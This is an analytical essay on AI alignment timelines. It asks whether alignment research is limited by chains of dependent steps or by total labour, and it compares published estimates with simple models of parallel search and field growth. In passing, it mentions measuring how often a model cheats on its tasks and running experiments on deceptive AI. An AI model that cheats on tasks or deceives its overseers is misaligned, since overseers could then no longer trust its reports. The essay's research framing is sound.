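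Dearnaley made a similar conversion himself. He calculated that after five years the field would have done about a quarter of the work with 20 percent growth, and about 40 percent with 50 percent growth. He concluded that the field should grow much faster and, if possible, get more time. He counted every researcher-year as equal progress, so his calculation includes no minimum time. The five-year programme would fail if the longest chain of dependent steps took even six years at human speed.

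His figures for steam engines suggest how such a chain could go unnoticed in a total. Boiler inspectors account for about two thirds of the labour, and many inspectors can work at once. The science of thermodynamics accounts for only 3 or 4 percent, but it took about sixty years, and Dearnaley thinks good safety work would have been impossible without most of it. Its serial depth may be less than sixty years, because on his figures an average of fewer than twenty people worked on it at a time, and more people might have finished sooner.

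P versus NP has taken far less labour than Apollo, yet Olah's diagram ranks it as harder. Dearnaley concludes that beyond Apollo the scale no longer measures the amount of work, but how much a problem needs new ideas that are hard to get by adding money and people. Such ideas could be hard to get because they depend on each other, which would be serial depth, or because very few people can have them. A position on the scale therefore doesn't translate into any one of the three units.

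Hubinger uses the same scale. He thinks alignment may well be as hard as Apollo, but doesn't say whether he means millions of researcher-years or a decade and a half of effort. His concern about time is clearer. He supports handing the hardest problems to automated researchers, but warns that the solutions might take a while and that companies in a race might not have that long.

### The estimates compared

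In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that making superintelligence safe may take "a huge amount of difficult work", and that people might need it done very fast. He gives no figure for the work or the time. The model with 1,000 researcher-years comes from Soares's *A note about differential technological development* (2022).

| Estimate | Unit stated | Left unstated | Field size or speed assumed |
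|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2022 | 1,000 researcher-years, including four serial chunks of 25 years | How the chunks depend on each other | Human speed |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Calendar time: at least 30 years | Researcher-years and serial depth | None given; compares alignment with AI's past |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Calendar time: four years, with a fifth of its computing power | Researcher-years and serial depth | No headcount; relies on automated researchers |
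| Amodei, April 2025 | Calendar time: 5–10 years, for interpretability only | Researcher-years and serial depth | The field's "current trajectory" |
| Carlsmith, 2025 | None: "a huge amount" of work | All three | AI researchers as good as top experts, and faster |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Calendar time: 100 years, with retries | Researcher-years, serial depth and the number of retries | None given |
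| Hubinger, November 2025 | None: possibly as hard as Apollo | All three | Automated researchers, with people still closely involved |
| Dearnaley, 2026 | Researcher-years: about 10,000 done, 10–20 percent of the job | Serial depth | Growth of 20 or 50 percent a year |

Only one of these eight estimates, Soares's, gives a serial depth. He offered it as a simplified illustration and called even its 25 years optimistic. It is also the only estimate that implies what fraction of the research hours is serial (a tenth), and he chose that figure to make an argument.

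Other recent assessments do not measure effort. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that alignment is progressing too slowly for the rising stakes of more capable AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment makes no further progress, from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Both views are compatible with either a long or a short serial chain.

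### Missing units and switched units

Most of the eight estimates are merely incomplete. OpenAI could have added a headcount to its four years, and Amodei could have said what growth he assumed. Carlsmith leaves out every number, but his main conclusion, that automating alignment research is very important, doesn't depend on the unit. He describes human researchers as slow and scarce, and AI researchers could be faster and more numerous. He also lists running out of time as a way that alignment could fail, even with AI researchers as good as the best human ones.

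Other arguments start in one unit and end in another. Soares gives an example in a fictitious conversation, based on a true story, with a capabilities researcher. The researcher admits that there may be few "sidereal years" (calendar years) left once AI is close to dangerous, but expects many more "researcher years" because the best minds will want to work on alignment by then. The extra researchers would help if alignment is short of labour, but they would arrive too late if it is short of serial time, as Soares believes it is. Neither side shows in the conversation how much of the work must be done in sequence, though both arguments depend on it.

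Leike makes a similar switch, describing the problem as a shortage of calendar time and the remedy as an amount of work. He told Filan that AI might improve a lot from week to week, and that a good way to keep up would be automated researchers who do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". A thousand years of work in a week could come from 52,000 researchers at human speed, who would advance any single chain of dependent steps by at most a week. It could also come from one researcher working 52,000 times as fast as a person, who could advance a chain by a thousand years if nothing else held up the work.

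*Could we automate AI alignment research?* tests Leike's remark with Amdahl's law. A single line of work could go 52,000 times as fast only if people did no more than about one part in 52,000 of it at their usual speed. Leike spoke of automating 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks, which would limit the speedup to a hundredfold or a thousandfold. About fifty people, each sped up a thousandfold, could still produce a thousand researcher-years a week, but a chain of dependent steps would advance by only about nineteen years' worth of work in that week.

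## How long is the chain of dependent steps in alignment?

Soares bases his expectation of a long chain on the history of mathematics and physics. People who expect a shorter chain, or who think nobody can know its length, look at business, engineering and the experiments that many alignment researchers now run.

### The case for a long chain

Soares finds it hard to imagine Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry (the study of shapes that polynomial equations describe), without one researcher withdrawing for several years to rework the basic concepts. On this view, a larger team would not have helped much, because one person had to do the rethinking.

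Soares also argues that a field often grows up around slightly wrong concepts, and that the people who built their careers on those concepts seldom replace them. But their work gives a new generation the technical skill to understand the problem, and that generation is young enough to approach it differently. Soares sees this pattern in mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics, and he quotes Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die. If alignment needs three such replacements in a row, he argues, a field would struggle to fit them into five years, whatever its size.

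Soares thinks only some alignment work is like this. His rule of thumb is that work is easy to divide among people when it is close to observing how current systems behave, and hard to divide when it depends on having the right theory. Many researchers could study one artificial mind at the same time if they had good tools for seeing inside it, but a theory of what minds are and how they pursue goals would have to develop step by step. He places much of today's research somewhere between the two. One of his defenders added that the theoretical work aims to find out how alignment could work at all, not to prove a particular AI safe, which nobody could do by deduction.

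Interpretability is hard to place by this rule. Many people can examine different parts of a model at once, but one reader pointed out that somebody first had to work out how to interpret transformers, the networks behind most language models. The reader added that some of the work depends on how capable the models are. People can make little sense of the features that small image networks learn from handwritten digits, but they can mostly understand those that much larger networks learn from photographs. If other alignment steps also require studying a more capable model, part of the chain depends on capabilities research, and alignment researchers cannot shorten that part by starting early.

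### How long general relativity took

Historians have studied Einstein's work closely enough to check the analogy. He had his basic idea in 1907, while trying to extend the principle of relativity to accelerated motion, and published the final equations in November 1915. Straumann (2011), *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, therefore puts the journey at about eight years. But until 1911 Einstein worked mainly on quantum physics and published nothing more about gravity, though he later recalled thinking about it constantly. He then began working on gravity in earnest, and by late 1912 he had very nearly reached the final theory. He abandoned it for reasons that proved mistaken, and lost almost three years.

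The concentrated work that brought him so close thus took about a year and a half. Three rounds of eight years would take 24 years, close to the length of Soares's long chunks. Three rounds of a year and a half would take four and a half years, which would just fit into the five that Soares considers too short. The year-and-a-half figure is generous because it leaves out the wrong turn, while real research includes mistakes and Einstein could not tell that he was making one. It may also be generous to leave out the years before 1911, if his ideas were maturing while he worked on something else. Still, the same history supports both a chain that fits into five years and one that overruns them by almost two decades.

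A colleague might have saved Einstein much of the three years by questioning one of his assumptions. In his notebook he wrote down equations that match the final theory for weak gravitational fields. He gave them up partly because he was convinced that space must be flat wherever a field is weak and unchanging. He had warned in an earlier paper that this might be false, and Straumann wonders why he did not remember. His collaborator, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, published the wrong equations with him in 1913.

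Grossmann did save Einstein time in another way. In the summer of 1912 Einstein asked him whether a suitable geometry existed, and Grossmann came back the next day with the answer, according to *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (Weinstein, 2023). Bernhard Riemann founded that geometry in 1854, and later mathematicians developed it without waiting for a theory of gravity. The full chain behind general relativity is therefore much longer than eight years, but Einstein had to wait for only the last part of it. Nobody knows whether the mathematics that alignment needs already exists in another field. If it does, a colleague who knows that field could shorten the remaining chain by decades.

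Weinstein concludes that Grossmann and Einstein's friend Michele Besso contributed substantially, but that the basic framework remained mainly Einstein's. This supports Soares's view that one person did the central rebuilding, but it doesn't show that only one person could have done it. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström was publishing rival theories of gravity in 1912 and 1913. The mathematician David Hilbert derived the final theory at almost the same time as Einstein in 1915, while the two were writing to each other often. At least one other person could therefore take the last step once Einstein had taken the earlier ones and shared them.

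### Whether a new generation is necessary

Einstein's career fits poorly with Soares's claim about generations. He was 28 when he began to look beyond his special theory of relativity and 36 when he abandoned his equations of 1913. He replaced his basic concepts more than once in those eight years, without waiting for a younger generation to do it.

Quantum mechanics, which Soares counts on his side, supports him only in part. Physicists worked with an unsatisfactory patchwork of quantum rules for about 25 years after Planck's first paper in 1900. Werner Heisenberg, aged 23, then found a new starting point in the summer of 1925, and within two years perhaps a dozen people in several cities had built most of the modern theory. Heisenberg's age and the long wait before him fit the generational pattern. But Erwin Schrödinger was 38 when he published his version, and the rebuilding was fast and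 shared. More cases of fast, shared work like this would count against Soares, especially if they didn't follow decades of confusion.

Sources also disagree about how turnover affects research. Soares values newcomers because they are not attached to the old concepts, while *Economic growth and parallelization of work* counts it as a loss when someone who starts off ignorant replaces an experienced researcher. Both effects could be real. In either case, the delay comes from human careers and training. It would appear in the task graph as a step called "raise new researchers", which a field could remove if it found another way to give up bad concepts.

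### Business schedules and wartime engineering

Ord questioned how far ahead serial depth requires people to start. In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, he noted that examples from business seem to cover a couple of years at most. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which experts gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. A two-year chain would therefore have given people in 2014 almost no reason to hurry. Ord also thought that specific research done so early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong problem.

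Business examples probably understate the serial depth of new science. Companies tend to choose projects they can finish with methods they already have, so a twenty-year chain would rarely appear in a study of project management. Ord's figure is useful mainly as a warning that the best-documented evidence for serial constraints comes from short projects. With a five-year deadline, though, even a two-year chain would matter, because it would be unsafe to wait until the fourth year to start it.

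A reader of Soares's post objected that all his examples are mathematical or theoretical, and that theory is almost uniquely serial among human activities. (This may not hold for AI systems, which have recently proved long-open theorems.) Engineering is much easier to divide among people, the reader argued, citing how fast technology advances in wartime. If making AI safe is mostly engineering, Einstein and Grothendieck are the wrong comparison.

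The reply was that Soares's choice of examples was no accident. Alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it under realistic constraints. Once somebody has worked that out, many engineers could probably share the remaining work. The reply cited a 2013 essay, *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. According to the essay, people are fairly good at turning mathematics into working technology but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. One of its examples of success is superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 idea that perfectly rational players of a game should cooperate because they know they will all reason alike. Participants in workshops at Yudkowsky's institute seemed to have turned most of this into mathematics. That step took about thirty years of calendar time, but very few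 people worked on it for most of those years.

The wartime evidence fits the reply fairly well. The Manhattan Project employed a huge workforce and produced an atomic bomb in a few years, but it started after physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The project shows how quickly people can carry out a job once they know roughly what it is, but it is weak evidence about how quickly they can work out what the job is.

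In 2013, Paul Christiano objected to a similar argument of Yudkowsky's by comparing AI to a dam that is safe only if its builders understand it well. People would not normally worry that, if more builders were hired, someone might find a crude way to build the dam before they understood it well enough. Christiano thought experience with important technologies suggested the opposite. His comparison assumes that theory and construction advance together, as they mostly have in engineering, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky expect construction to advance faster than theory in AI.

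The reply becomes less plausible if engineers keep finding methods, without new theory, that make each more capable model behave as intended, and more plausible if methods that work well on one generation of models fail on the next for reasons nobody can explain.

### Testable research can still be serial

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it, which gives him a more optimistic view of much alignment work. Sometimes a single number is enough, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Most empirical science requires more judgement, but people can settle many disagreements with experiments and others with formal methods. Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people have neither and can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

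He regards a lot of alignment research as ordinary empirical science, which he thinks humanity is fairly good at judging. The conceptual part includes theories of agency, accounts of how AI might become dangerous and the overall case that a particular system is safe. Some conceptual questions become empirical over time. As models have become more capable, researchers have found ways to run experiments on questions about deceptive AI that they could once only debate.

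Carlsmith divides research by whether it can be tested, while Soares divides it by whether its steps must be done in order. These divisions are easy to confuse. Soares uses relativity as a model of serial work, while Carlsmith excludes it from conceptual research because people could test its predictions. They can both be right, since every step in a long chain may be testable. Untestable work can also be done in parallel. For example, a hundred people could each write down a different untestable worry about AI in the same afternoon. If alignment were shown to be ordinary science, it would be easier to judge, but its chain of dependent steps could still be long.

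Experiments themselves have some serial depth. Trammell points out that a training run consists partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets researchers do more runs at once, but shortening each run takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. An experiment that depends on the result of another adds its full length to the chain, even when everybody agrees how to interpret both results.

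Testing could shorten a chain by exposing mistakes sooner, but only if researchers act on what they find. In 1913 Einstein and Besso used the mistaken equations to calculate the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. They got about 18 arcseconds a century, far short of the roughly 43 that astronomers could not explain. Einstein kept the equations for another two years. In 1915 he repeated the calculation with better equations, and the result matched the astronomers' figure. He also realised that his old assumption about flat space was wrong.

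To support his optimism, Carlsmith asks how much untestable conceptual research people needed to build rockets and nuclear reactors, and he evidently thinks the answer is not much. He still expects that building superintelligence safely will take a good deal of conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that a nearer goal, an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, will not require major untestable advances. Persistent disagreement about what the experiments mean for more capable models would count against his view, because it would show that people still had to settle the question by thinking and arguing. He acknowledges that researchers already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

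### Depth belongs to a route

Soares's three conceptual revolutions apply to one approach, in which people first develop a good theory and then build from it. Serial depth depends on the approach, so a different one might require fewer revolutions, or none.

Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to work out how to align superintelligence, but now thinks this was the wrong question. He would prefer that people first build an expert-level AI researcher, which then helps with the rest. He argues that building such a researcher can be no harder than the full problem, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be one. This argument is about difficulty and doesn't by itself show whether the new route has fewer dependent steps. The route has its own sequence of building, checking and improving systems, and Carlsmith does not count the steps.

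One reader of Soares's post accepted his argument only if success requires a comprehensive theory. The reader's alternative was a craft, meaning a collection of methods good enough for today's AI. That AI could then help researchers find methods for the next, more capable AI before anyone built it. This replaces a few very long steps with many short ones, but the total depth could still be large, and developers would have to wait at every stage until the methods were ready.

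People who write down a route in advance are likely to overlook alternatives. Yudkowsky described this mistake in his 2013 exchange with Christiano, while defending his own argument. He said he could make the Moon landing look impossible by listing everything that supposedly had to happen first. Some items on the list would be unnecessary, and the list would omit other ways to reach the same result. His point was about probability, but it applies equally to depth, because each unnecessary item on the longest path makes the chain look longer than it is.

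In the same exchange, Yudkowsky put the odds at between 2:1 and 4:1 that friendly AI involves problems of insight that are harder to divide up than the work on unfriendly AI. These odds only compare the two kinds of work, and he did not say how long either chain is. He wrote that even 80 years would not make him relax, because there was no obvious threshold for sufficient serial depth.

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that solving a problem takes a long chain of dependent steps. Liu and colleagues note that complexity theorists have known for half a century that some problems resist parallelization. The standard results depend on an unproved assumption about which computations can be split up, and they apply to problems with an exact definition of the input and the correct output. Alignment has no such definition, so nobody can yet use these results to show that it has a minimum serial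 depth.

Finishing the work would not fully settle the question either. Researchers could use their records to measure the depth of the route they took, but that would only be an upper limit on the depth the problem required, because they may have missed shorter routes. Einstein wrote that, once one has the answer, "any intelligent student can grasp it without too much trouble". A student can now learn in months what he took years to find, because the student does not have to search.

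### Searching for the next step

Much of a long chain may consist of searching, and people can search in parallel even when the steps must come one after another. Suppose alignment needs three new sets of concepts in sequence, and a lone researcher would take eight years on average to find and develop each one. Part of the eight years is search, with the same chance of success every month. The rest is development, which nobody can speed up. If N people search independently and share any success immediately, the average search time falls to 1/N of the lone researcher's, but the development time stays the same. The table gives the average number of years for all three rounds.

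| Development time per round | 1 researcher | 10 researchers | 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 2 years | 24 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| 4 years | 24 | 13.2 | 12.1 |
| 8 years | 24 | 24 | 24 |

A lone researcher takes 24 years in every row, so a historian who knew only that figure couldn't tell the rows apart. Soares's historical examples have the same limitation. They show that a few people needed a long time, but not how much of that time they spent looking for the next step. A hundred independent searchers could finish well within five years if each round needed one year of development, but if each round needed two, no number of searchers could finish in that time.

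The example also shows why one critic thought Soares's argument assumed ideal allocation. Soares's advice to protect serial work is most useful if people can recognise which tasks are on the longest chain. In practice, institutions may put researchers on the wrong tasks, and people may not know which theoretical problem matters until they see the results of many parallel experiments. When another participant questioned the criticism, the critic clarified that uncertainty weakens the case for favouring work that merely looks serial, although Soares's argument does not logically require a perfect allocator.

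Another participant had simulated a field in which a few ideas are worth far more than all the others. The value of the best idea grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so extra people were very useful. The participant still agreed with Soares that a field needs a minimum amount of time if every idea takes a certain number of years to pay off. That number is the development time in the table, and neither side has measured it for alignment.

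Independence is a strong assumption, because researchers who share a teacher or a favourite theory tend to try the same approaches. Soares has complained that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning they don't add to each other's work. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because all the Einsteins would have had the same biases. A hundred copies of Einstein in 1912 might all have believed that space was flat in a weak field.

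Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how far AI research can be split up. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The experimenters would have to separate the limits of parallel work from the tendency of a problem to get harder as the easy gains run out. They could also give the agents better coordination tools and see whether larger groups become useful. The same design could work for the parts of alignment where progress can be clearly scored. For the theoretical work that Soares considers most serial, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as progress.

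## Can more researchers make up for less time?

Generalizing from the people he knew, Soares complained in 2023 that highly skilled people do not "stack", meaning that four times as many of them do not finish the work in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a newcomer with enough vision to lead research nearly always sets off in a new direction. He saw no synergy between Yudkowsky's work and Christiano's, and he thought three more research leaders had done little to speed up those two or each other. He had also tried several ways of getting such people to lead research in the same direction and failed.

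Soares did not think the researchers were doing anything wrong. The range of possible approaches is very broad, few people have an intuition that can guide them through it, and those who do probably have different intuitions. He considered this a healthy way for a field to begin, but worried that it meant new leaders would save little time.

Trammell explains that extra researchers differ from extra factories because people need to find an idea only once. A second factory can double output by making the same goods as the first, but a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Soares says that alignment researchers divide the work easily enough, but their results don't combine.

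Soares illustrated the consequence with what he called a "crappy toy model", in which every research leader has an approach that would work, but only after 30 years of study. However many leaders join, the first solution arrives 30 years after the first of them started. Soares thought that like-minded colleagues and good support staff might double one leader's speed, which would cut the wait to 15 years, but in this model a second leader would not shorten it. He accepted that real approaches take different amounts of time, so extra leaders should reduce the expected time at least a little.

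Some readers thought the failure to stack had more ordinary causes. One blamed the alignment community's habits, saying that its forums tended to reward original formulations, whereas academic journals seldom publish reinventions of existing concepts, so academics have to build on earlier work. Another pointed out that good AI researchers are usually not good project managers, and that even professional managers work very hard for a chance of halving a project's duration. If these readers are right, Soares was partly observing a coordination problem of the kind Brooks described, and better organisation could reduce it. Soares gave no details of his own attempts, so it is hard to know how much they prove.

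Another reply was that early leaders help later ones by publishing which directions they have tried, so that someone who joins late can choose a more direct approach. Suppose this help means that a leader who joins after ten years needs only 15 more. The solution then arrives in year 25 instead of year 30. But the newcomer could not have saved those five years by starting at the beginning, because the saving depends on ten years of earlier work. The saving is therefore a small example of serial depth.

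### Better odds and the same minimum time

Most of the replies questioned the fixed 30 years. One reader proposed giving each path the same chance of success every year, with an average wait of 30 years. With *n* independent paths, the average wait for the first success is then 30/*n* years, as in the parallel search for new concepts. Ten leaders would need three years on average, and a hundred would need less than four months. Four months is hard to believe for human researchers starting from little more than an intuition, so the model evidently lacks a minimum time.

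Other readers thought that most directions fail, and that nobody can tell which ones will without exploring them. On this view, adding people raises the chance that at least one of them is working on a direction that succeeds. If each direction independently has probability *p* of succeeding before the deadline, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

We can combine these replies with Soares's model. Suppose that only one direction in ten can work, and that a workable one takes ten years plus a further period that averages twenty years and could end at any time. Suppose also that every leader takes a different direction and that they all start now. The table gives the chance that somebody succeeds before the deadline.

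| Deadline | 1 direction | 10 directions | 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 years | 1% | 9% | 62% |
| 20 years | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 30 years | 6% | 48% | Over 99% |

A hundred directions with 12 years have a better chance than ten directions with 20, so here more people make up for eight lost years. But if the hundred have only 10 years, their chance falls from 62 percent to zero. Soares and his critics can therefore both be right. Adding leaders raises the odds of success once enough time has passed, but it doesn't shorten the ten years that every workable path requires.

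Adding researchers can also improve the best idea. In the simulation of a field with a few outstanding ideas, the value of the best one grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. That result depends on how common outstanding ideas are. Suppose the chance that an idea is worth more than *x* falls in proportion to *x*<sup>−α</sup>, with α above 1. The expected value of the best of *n* ideas then grows roughly as *n*<sup>1/α</sup>. Nobody has measured α for alignment, but ten times as many attempts would make the best idea about eight times as valuable if α were 1.1, and only about three times as valuable if it were 2.

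### The last two years of a growing field

A field that is growing has more to lose from a missing year than its size today suggests. Suppose 100 researchers work on alignment and their number grows steadily by 25 percent a year for ten years. The total work, in researcher-years, is

100 × (1.25<sup>10</sup> − 1) / ln 1.25 ≈ 3,700

The field ends the period with about 930 people, and about 1,500 of its 3,700 researcher-years of work, or 40 percent, happen in the last two years. If AGI arrives two years before the end of the period, the field loses 40 percent of its labour but 20 percent of its calendar time.

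Funders could in principle replace the lost labour. To fit 3,700 researcher-years into eight years, the field would have to grow by about 38 percent a year instead of 25. But a nine-year chain of research steps, each dependent on the one before, would not fit into eight years at any rate of growth.

Faster growth would also make the field less experienced. If nobody leaves, a field growing by 25 percent a year always has about half its members in their first three years. At 38 percent growth, the share is more than 60 percent. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects people to want far more safety researchers at short notice in the final period before AGI. He argues that there would be a limit to this hiring, because they would soon be recruiting people who know less about the subject or need a lot of training.

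The 40 percent figure assumes that the field grows on the same schedule whenever AGI arrives. If people instead join because AGI is near, an earlier AGI would bring them in earlier, and the years lost would be the first two, which contain only about 250 researcher-years, or 7 percent of the total. Interest in alignment may well respond quickly to impressive new systems, but training takes time, so a field of 100 could not immediately grow to the 156 it would otherwise have reached two years later. The loss of labour is therefore between 7 and 40 percent, while the loss of calendar time is 20 percent in either case.

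### Speeding up AI to help alignment

The fictional capabilities researcher in Soares's dialogue is counting on this late growth. The researcher wants to build advanced AI sooner so that alignment researchers have an artificial mind to study, and is personally willing to stop just before the work becomes dangerous. Soares answers that little time will be left by then, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, AI researchers publish most of their important insights, computer security is poor, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to continue.

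The researcher still expects plenty of researcher-years, partly because people will take the problem more seriously once it is close and because there will be more money in solving it. Soares doubts that the world will react so sensibly, but he argues that alignment would fail even if it did, because too much of the work is serial.

The researcher's case requires that the part of the chain left at the brink fits into the remaining years, and that the newcomers arrive and become useful in time. Carlsmith worries about this even if AI does much of the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he describes a shortage of money, staff or computing power as an extremely serious way for the effort to fail, and he concludes that restraint on capabilities is still extremely important.

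Soares's case holds only if the chain is too long to finish in those last years, people can advance it now, before the advanced systems exist, and somebody is doing so. If nobody works on the longest chain for ten years, losing two of those years would not set it back.

Soares says he has heard people defend the trade as two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress. Measured in researcher-years, this trade would be very favourable. Suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment and 20,000 on capabilities, and that progress towards AGI is proportional to labour. One extra researcher-year of capabilities work then brings AGI closer by a 20,000th of a year, or about 26 minutes. In that time the alignment field does a twentieth of a researcher-year of work. A project that produces two researcher-years of alignment work for every one of capabilities work therefore adds forty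 times as much alignment labour as it removes.

If that alignment work is not on the longest chain, the project does not advance the chain and leaves 26 minutes less to finish it. One such project has little effect, but if all 1,000 alignment researchers added a researcher-year of capabilities work every year, AGI that was ten years away would arrive nearly six months early. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post from the AI company Conjecture, warns that small accelerations would add up in this way if every alignment researcher excused their own.

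Christiano's work at OpenAI is a real example of the trade. From 2017 to 2020 he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. He thought researchers would make better progress on harder alignment problems if they first built the simple solution and saw how it failed. Several more ambitious methods use the same components. He later made what he called a wild guess that his work there, including some on early language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. An alignment field of 1,000 people would lose about eight researcher-years if it had three fewer days, and RLHF could easily have been worth more than that.

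A critic thought the work had taken away much more time. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that the product had done as much for capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well, and that people would soon have noticed how capable language models had become anyway. They disagreed about how many days the work took away, which anyone would need to know before deciding whether its alignment benefits justified it.

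The Conjecture post also argued that early accelerations are worse than they look because progress compounds. A critic who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that steady exponential growth does not have this effect. If capabilities double every year, a one-off advance of 1 percent brings every later milestone forward by about five days, whether the advance comes one year or ten years before AGI. The time lost is the time everyone else would have taken to make the same advance.

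Another commenter suggested that the argument might work if growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest such model, a 1 percent advance removes about 1 percent of the time remaining, which is 36 days if AGI is ten years away but less than four days if it is one year away. Early capabilities work would then remove the most time, and that time would come from the years when the alignment field is smallest.

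### Steps that must wait for better systems

The strongest reply to Soares is that some steps cannot begin until there are more advanced systems to study. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* (2023) observes that people who worked on alignment before language models did not expect the most powerful AI to be language models. If the design of AGI is just as unexpected, most good alignment research will happen in the few years after that design becomes clear. It would then make little difference whether AGI was five years away or fifteen.

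*Are short timelines actually bad?*, also from 2023, considers time spent demonstrating dangers in powerful systems and trying out solutions far more valuable than time spent thinking at a whiteboard. Sam Bowman of Anthropic reasons similarly about his own company in *The Checklist* (2024). He writes that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to the most advanced models, and he makes keeping up on capabilities one of its goals.

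But having to wait for a system is not by itself a reason to hurry towards it. Byrnes points out that the final period before AGI will come eventually anyway. Bringing it forward by several years is like having all the alignment researchers hibernate for those years and then return to work. They would face the same final period without what they could have learned in those years.

Speeding up AI progress can help only if it lengthens the time between the first systems worth studying and AGI. Christiano thought it often would. He considered it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring AGI only half a year closer, because investment, progress in computing and training new people all take time. Alignment researchers would then lose a year now and gain half a year later, which breaks even if later years are worth twice as much as present ones. He also thought most of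 the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as similar work done closer to the danger.

Even so, Christiano did not conclude that people should accelerate AI. He thought faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and probably harmful since. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, also questioned whether fast progress now leads to slower progress later. In the group's data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards. The data set was small and the analysis informal, but the result is some evidence against getting the half year back.

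Much depends on the shape of the chain. Suppose the first systems worth studying are seven years away and AGI is ten. The table shows when each example chain would be finished. Each begins with theory, which people can start now, and may end with work that needs those systems.

| Chain | Systems in year 7, AGI in year 10 | Systems in year 5, AGI in year 8 | Systems in year 5, AGI in year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
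| 10 years of theory | Year 10, in time | Year 10, too late | Year 10, too late |
| 6 years of theory, 3 of study | Year 10, in time | Year 9, too late | Year 9, in time |
| 1 year of theory, 3 of study | Year 10, in time | Year 8, in time | Year 8, in time |
| 1 year of theory, 4 of study | Year 11, too late | Year 9, too late | Year 9, in time |

Bringing both dates forward by two years never lets researchers finish a chain they otherwise couldn't, as Byrnes's argument implies, and it leaves too little time for two of them. The third chain can still be finished, because its researchers would have spent most of the lost time waiting. Bringing the systems forward by two years and AGI by one lets researchers finish the last chain, which would otherwise be impossible. But it still leaves too little time for the chain that is all theory, which most resembles what Soares has in mind.

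Some early steps are also easy to overlook because they are not research. According to Byrnes, it can take years for a counterintuitive idea to win broad acceptance, for people to develop good ways of teaching it, and for engineers to build and test supporting tools. If the first advanced systems show that the whole approach is wrong, researchers may have to start from scratch, and the last few years may be too short for that.

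Early theoretical work may also shorten later research. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that even partial progress on slow theoretical subjects is worth making before AI takes over much of the research, because people who understand a subject can direct AI towards useful questions. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) distinguishes two ways of valuing such work. If early human work simply adds to what AI produces later, 100 units from humans and 900 from AI would make the human share a tenth of the total. If it multiplies what AI can do, each early unit might be worth ten later, and doubling the early work would double the final result. In the second case, losing a year now does a lot of harm even when most of the work comes later.

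### Early work on the wrong problem

Early research can also fail to help because it is aimed at the wrong thing. Ord called this nearsightedness in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It might later turn out that AI was not the most important risk, that another part of the AI problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better route. Later tools might also make the same work much easier. Because of these possibilities, he suggested discounting early research by a factor of ten or more.

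In the field that grows by 25 percent a year, such a discount makes it even more important which years are lost. Suppose work in the first five years is worth a tenth as much as later work. The 3,700 researcher-years are then worth about 2,900 later ones. Losing the last two years would remove 52 percent of that value, compared with less than 1 percent for the first two.

Nearsightedness also weakens the serial argument, because a step on the wrong chain doesn't shorten the right one. If the field changes direction in year five, the work done before then may contribute very little. Soares's three conceptual revolutions partly answer this objection, because he thinks a field finds better concepts by working with bad ones for a while. If he is right, the early mistakes are steps in the chain, and researchers who wait to understand the problem better before starting might never do so.

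Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of labour later. He also supported some early specialist research, mainly because it could show which problems were real and give the subject enough academic credibility to attract many more researchers. Soares argued for the reverse order, in which the slow theoretical work has to start first.

By March 2026 Ord was giving more weight to work that takes years to produce results. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, his median date for AI that could transform the world is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He sees about a 20 percent chance that it arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. For somebody who puts that chance at 50 percent, the project keeps only half its value. Ord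 guesses that if a person's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

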